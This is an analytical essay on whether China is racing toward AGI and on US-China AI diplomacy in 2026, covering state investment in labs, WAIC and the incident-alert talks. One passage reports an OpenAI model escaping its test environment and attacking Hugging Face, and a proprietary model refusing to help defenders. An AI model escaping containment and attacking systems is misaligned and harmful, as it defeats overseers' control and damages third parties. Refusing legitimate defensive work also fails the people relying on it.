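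Other contributors to the April 2025 forum saw more ambition in Beijing than Loke did. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read Xi's call for self-reliance in chips and software as a response to an existential threat, and concluded that the contest for "AI supremacy" was under way.

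Triolo's view is partly compatible with Loke's, since a country might seek supremacy through adoption. But he also reported a growing sense among Chinese leaders that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it against China. That perceived threat gives China a reason to start racing even if it would rather not. Loke did not address this reason in her contribution.

AGI had also appeared in official language. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a believer and a sceptic debate whether China is racing to AGI. The believer points out that the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" in spring 2023, and the sceptic accepts that this was a first for China's top leaders. Earlier in the debate, the sceptic argues that Beijing used to favour narrow applications such as facial recognition, and that its AI "megaproject" cost only about $300 million and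 funded dozens of small research projects.

The March 2026 five-year plan went further, promising to "explore development paths" for AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Its author, Kendra Schaefer, thinks the cautious verb suggests Beijing is not convinced that scaling up current models is the only route.

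The translation is disputed. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new plan, Costigan noted that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose" AI. It describes the range of a system's uses, whereas American definitions usually refer to human-like intelligence. A commenter on the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* adds that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, which would make the new wording less of a departure. Costigan also noted that the government's 2026 work report did not mention AGI. She took the plan and the report together to mean that officials see AGI as a worthwhile, longer-term pursuit.

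The second premise needs updating because China's national policy now includes exploring AGI, at least on the more ambitious translation. That is still far from making AGI a target.

CSET analysts challenge the idea that a focus on spreading AI through society implies a lack of interest in AGI. They agree that China is ahead in this diffusion but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". Besides large language models, China is investing in brain-inspired systems, brain–computer interfaces and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes leading state-funded institutes pursuing the embodied route. The new five-year plan also includes a project to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

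If embodied AI is a path to AGI, as several prominent Chinese scientists believe, then putting AI into robots and city services is both diffusion and AGI research. The third premise would still be true, but it would no longer be evidence against China's interest in AGI. Someone looking for a Manhattan Project in a single enormous data centre might also miss this work. Still, backing several speculative methods at once looks more like hedging than racing. The CSET objection shows that China is pursuing AGI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could accept, but not that it is racing to get there first.

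### Ambitious laboratories and state money

Some Chinese companies certainly have AGI in mind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI and competes more on efficiency, adoption and physical products. These exceptions are important because DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of China's best-known models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also praise both companies' open models.

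The state now has a financial interest in some of these companies. DeepSeek took its first outside investment in 2026, and Lazarus (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that it came from the Chinese government. By July, DeepSeek's backers included the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek is therefore partly state-owned, but Fortune still describes it as owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Lazarus says Liang controls nearly all of it.

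According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange and not a strong source, the state fund's stake is about 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million), and the fund kept voting rights that the other investors did not get.

Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi chatbot, is another case besides DeepSeek. Funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments have bought into the company. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) describes this wave of investment as a "strategic national move" towards technological self-sufficiency.

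These investments weaken Loke's April 2025 claim that the government was not backing chosen champions. They are also hard to reconcile with the essay's suggestion that a new private-sector law signalled a "relaxation of state control". VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a China "obsessed with state control and adoption", which fits the essay's account of adoption but not its suggestion that control was relaxing.

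But the investments do not amount to a Manhattan Project. According to Brookings, four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, thousands of times the reported state stake in DeepSeek. A state shareholding does not prove a race to AGI either. According to The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty*, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories at about the same time. In the 2026 DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale argued that the Chinese state does not tell companies which models to build, but uses subsidies and procurement to make its own priorities the cheapest option. This is close to the "measured role" Loke described.

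### Does the argument need China not to be racing at all?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's title compares China with US companies. The contrast shrinks if the same test applies to both countries. If companies' ambitions count, Chinese companies are in the race too, with less money and fewer chips. If only state policy counts, the United States was not clearly racing to AGI in September 2025 either, since the essay describes the Trump administration as more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor. The remaining differences are in scale and official emphasis.

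That is probably enough to support the case for cooperation, because governments negotiate with each other, and a government that has not staked its future on reaching AGI first gives up less by accepting limits on dangerous capabilities. China has plenty of ways to make its companies comply, including licensing-style rules and now shares in some of them. Liang's ambitions seriously weaken the argument only if the state adopts them or cannot restrain him.

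The essay needs more than this to answer the American lobbyists, who say that slowing down would let China get ahead. Whether it would depends on how quickly Chinese laboratories could catch up, whatever their government intends. Brookings judged that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched the leading American models of the time on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Some of that may have come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company following so closely could take the lead if the Americans stopped, even if China had never adopted a policy of racing. In her 2024 interview, Loke gave this small gap as her reason for wanting the two countries to keep talking.

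It is also unclear how long China's present policy will last. Brookings attributes it partly to choice and partly to necessity, because American export controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese companies from competing on computing power. If necessity is the main cause, the policy could change once chips become plentiful. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, however, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, which points towards choice. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have had good reason to buy as many chips as it could, although one preparing for a longer contest might also have limited imports.

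## What does Loke make of China's 2026 proposals, and has Washington responded?

In July 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech at WAIC for the first time in the conference's nine years. Until then, foreign analysts had relied mostly on official summaries of closed Politburo sessions, such as the one Loke wrote about in April 2025. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of four commentaries from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Loke discussed the strategy behind Xi's speech and argued that the United States should coordinate with China on some of AI's risks. The other three contributors reported what they had seen and heard in China.

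### What China launched

On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the center, describes it as an initiative to build AI infrastructure and skills in developing countries. In his speech, Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from those countries, and cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union.

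Two Chinese agencies issued documents with a similar appeal. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Johanna Costigan points to the planning commission's promise of scientific "goods" for the Global South. The cyberspace regulator's initiative on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, has a section on respecting different models of governance. Costigan thinks such offers are persuasive in countries without a leading AI laboratory, which is most of the world, but she doubts that China would put diversity ahead of its own political preferences.

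The UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject, and Secretary-General António Guterres used it to promote a fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity-building.

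WAICO thus offers much of what governments said in Geneva that they wanted, and the UN may soon offer it too. Graylin thinks China intended WAICO as a parallel institution that would set standards and create dependence on Chinese technology before the UN could agree on anything binding. He also thinks that, in practice, WAICO's programmes could join up with the proposed UN fund. He therefore recommends that Western countries take part as observers and in technical work.

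Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China is closer to the first interpretation. In the DigiChina forum, she calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader membership before she believes this one is gaining ground.

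In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China offered to discuss a new institution within the UN framework. WAICO is outside that framework, though its founders invoke the principles of the UN Charter. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson again called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Loke does not discuss WAICO or the Geneva meeting in her commentary.

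### Openness as a strategy

Loke calls the speech Xi's clearest statement so far of what China wants from AI. In her summary, he set out four aims: openness and shared development, awareness and control of risks, cultural diversity, and global governance by consensus. She sees openness as central to all four.

She uses "openness" to mean more than open-weight models. She expects the Chinese government to encourage companies to keep sharing know-how, infrastructure and other resources so that people elsewhere can build, own and run AI systems. She considers it "almost beside the point" whether future Chinese models have open weights. This extends her 2025 argument about diffusion. A country that expects to gain from the wide use of AI has less reason to think that a lead of a few months will be decisive.

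A definition this broad makes the claim hard to test. Beijing could stop companies from publishing their best weights and still call itself open, as long as it offered training and cheap access. Loke does not say what would count as evidence against the commitment.

Loke traces the strategy to American pressure. The first Trump administration sanctioned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and later its larger rival Huawei. Within weeks of the ZTE measures, Xi told leading scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors. Chinese policymakers then debated which parts of the chip supply chain to bring home, and decided to develop core technologies domestically while keeping their links with innovators abroad. Biden's chip controls added to the pressure, and the success of DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024 showed that open models could improve China's standing.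 She sees the 2026 speech as the culmination of this history.

Graylin, by contrast, concludes from his conversations in Shanghai that commerce drives the openness of Chinese models more than politics does. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the laboratories look abroad for growth, and their leaders described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter. Both accounts can be true, since a government can adopt as strategy what its companies already find profitable. But openness may not stay profitable. Schaefer notes that training costs are rising, which makes companies more tempted to build closed models they can charge for.

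Loke sharply criticizes the American alternative. She argues that by concentrating on its lead at the frontier and on containing China, the United States is becoming less competitive on accessibility, cost, soft power and its technology's appeal to developers. She says it is losing friends and influence abroad, while the lack of an inclusive vision at home has deepened anxiety about jobs and the environment. She gives no figures to support these claims.

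Graylin partly supports Loke's view. He reports that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, and that companies have reorganised around the shortage of chips. But he also finds that the controls hamper Chinese companies. Practitioners told him that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best international ones, and Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through offshore partners. He concludes that the controls are "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", but Loke's commentary includes only the second half of that conclusion.

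### Would Beijing restrict its best models?

News from the same month seemed to contradict the speech. According to Graylin, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released.

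The laboratory leaders Graylin met said they were under no pressure to close their models. He suggested three explanations: the government had not told them yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general move to closed weights. He called this the most important issue to follow over the next quarter. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, could not tell whether the discussion came from safety concerns or from fear that technology and know-how would leak abroad.

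Loke addresses warnings of a "blanket" ban on frontier open models and thinks one unlikely, though she does not mention these reports directly. She bases this on how China has regulated AI since 2023. Its rules on generated content target prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material, and the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions without deterring honest innovation. Companies have since released DeepSeek-V3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 under these rules. She expects officials to strike a similar balance on open-weight models by banning clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities", allowing experiments where developers can show care, and continuing to explore risk tiers, pre-release testing, disclosure and post-release monitoring. Her forecast is conditional on that balance holding.

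Schaefer also expects Beijing to stay with open source for now, because popular Chinese models give it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. But she puts more weight on tighter controls. Xi called for new laws, risk monitoring systems and emergency response mechanisms, and Schaefer predicts more testing before models are released and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

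Even a narrow rule could do a lot of damage to openness. Anyone can download published weights, so a limit on foreign access to a model would in practice prevent its developer from publishing them. If Beijing applied such a limit to only a handful of the strongest models, Loke's prediction of narrow prohibitions would be correct, but foreign developers would still lose the models they most want.

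### Xi's words about risk

Loke bases her case for cooperation on another part of the speech, in which Xi divided AI's risks into those "internal" and "external" to AI systems (her translation). She thinks this overlaps with Western concerns that developers may lose control of frontier models or give them the wrong aims, and that people may misuse them. She asks Washington to move from "containment instincts" to selective coordination with Beijing on these risks because the two countries, as the leading AI powers, have the most to lose from unsafe AI.

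The DigiChina forum translates what appears to be the same phrase, 内生和衍生, as "inherent and secondary". An inherent risk comes from the technology itself, which fits Loke's first category reasonably well. The second Chinese term literally means "derived", and derived risks could include unemployment or damage to social stability as well as misuse by criminals. Loke allows that the language differs between the two countries, but their categories may still overlap less on misuse than her translation implies.

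Arcesati finds firmer evidence in Xi's public speech, which contained his first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal suggests a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A leader could hold that view without having considered that a model might deceive its developers.

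Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in China's posture on AI safety. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system. Lu connects this to the progress of Chinese models, whose dangers seemed distant when they were far behind. Now that they are close to the frontier, she argues, China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action will follow.

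The sharpest disagreement is between two of Loke's fellow contributors, who attended the same conference. Graylin says that frontier laboratories treat safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators concentrate on information security and political content. He finds loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions are paying it more attention. He concludes that proposals framed around loss of control are "unlikely to gain traction", and that joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects.

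Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and thinks the outside world should now take China's safety community seriously. He says the Shanghai AI Lab builds the tools for testing frontier models, including the widely used evaluation platform OpenCompass, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for, up to catastrophic and existential ones. He also points out a weakness in this arrangement, since the Shanghai AI Lab develops its own models and there is little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to submit a model before release.

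Graylin was describing companies and regulators, and Triolo mostly research institutes, so both may be right. If so, the Chinese experts most interested in loss of control have the least power over developers. That is a problem for the half of Loke's proposal about coordination on control, which depends on how far Xi's words change what companies and regulators do. The other half, coordination on misuse, has support in all these accounts.

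Loke also uses a recent incident to show that the two countries' interests are not simply opposed. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, disclosed a cyber incident involving OpenAI. According to Triolo, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked the platform. Loke says defenders turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after a proprietary American one refused to help. The episode is good evidence that open-weight models can be useful across borders. It is weaker evidence about coordination between governments, since the model was already available and using it didn't require Beijing's cooperation.

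### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed at the Beijing summit in May, two months before WAIC, to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials supported them partly for a competitive reason: the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

At talks in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). However, officials from the two countries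 had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

Xi's state visit to Washington went ahead from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The governments established an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced almost the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. It said both sides had agreed to this name, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

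Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. In an October commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese outlet 玉渊谭天 cited people on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been short and that the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November. The commentary suggested that the two countries first define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They could then settle what to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also argued that more countries should have a voice.

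Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and he confirmed the incident channel, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

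Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump named super intelligence among the areas for more cooperation, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control, and by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding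 would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in Caixin still described it as set for that month. Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

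### How the agenda compares with Loke's request

The subjects of the talks are close to the ones Loke wanted. Testing before release can reveal both dangerous capabilities and signs that a model is hard to control, and an incident channel could be used for either kind of risk. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

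None of this shows that Loke influenced either government. The renewed talks were already on the agenda when she wrote, and she names risks to coordinate on without proposing an institution, a procedure or a first step. Other work is more specific. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended government talks on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Graylin reported a proposal, from a conference session on AGI, for a common way to classify and report incidents. The proposal was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow reached while they were still adversaries.

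Washington has not accepted her criticism of containment. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

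American policy in late 2026 therefore combines a kind of selective coordination with the containment that Loke wanted such coordination to replace. Her proposal allows for rivalry outside the shared risks, so the two do not contradict each other, but the combination may be difficult to sustain. Graylin's Chinese contacts named export controls and blacklists as their main grievance and doubted that the United States would keep any agreement it made.
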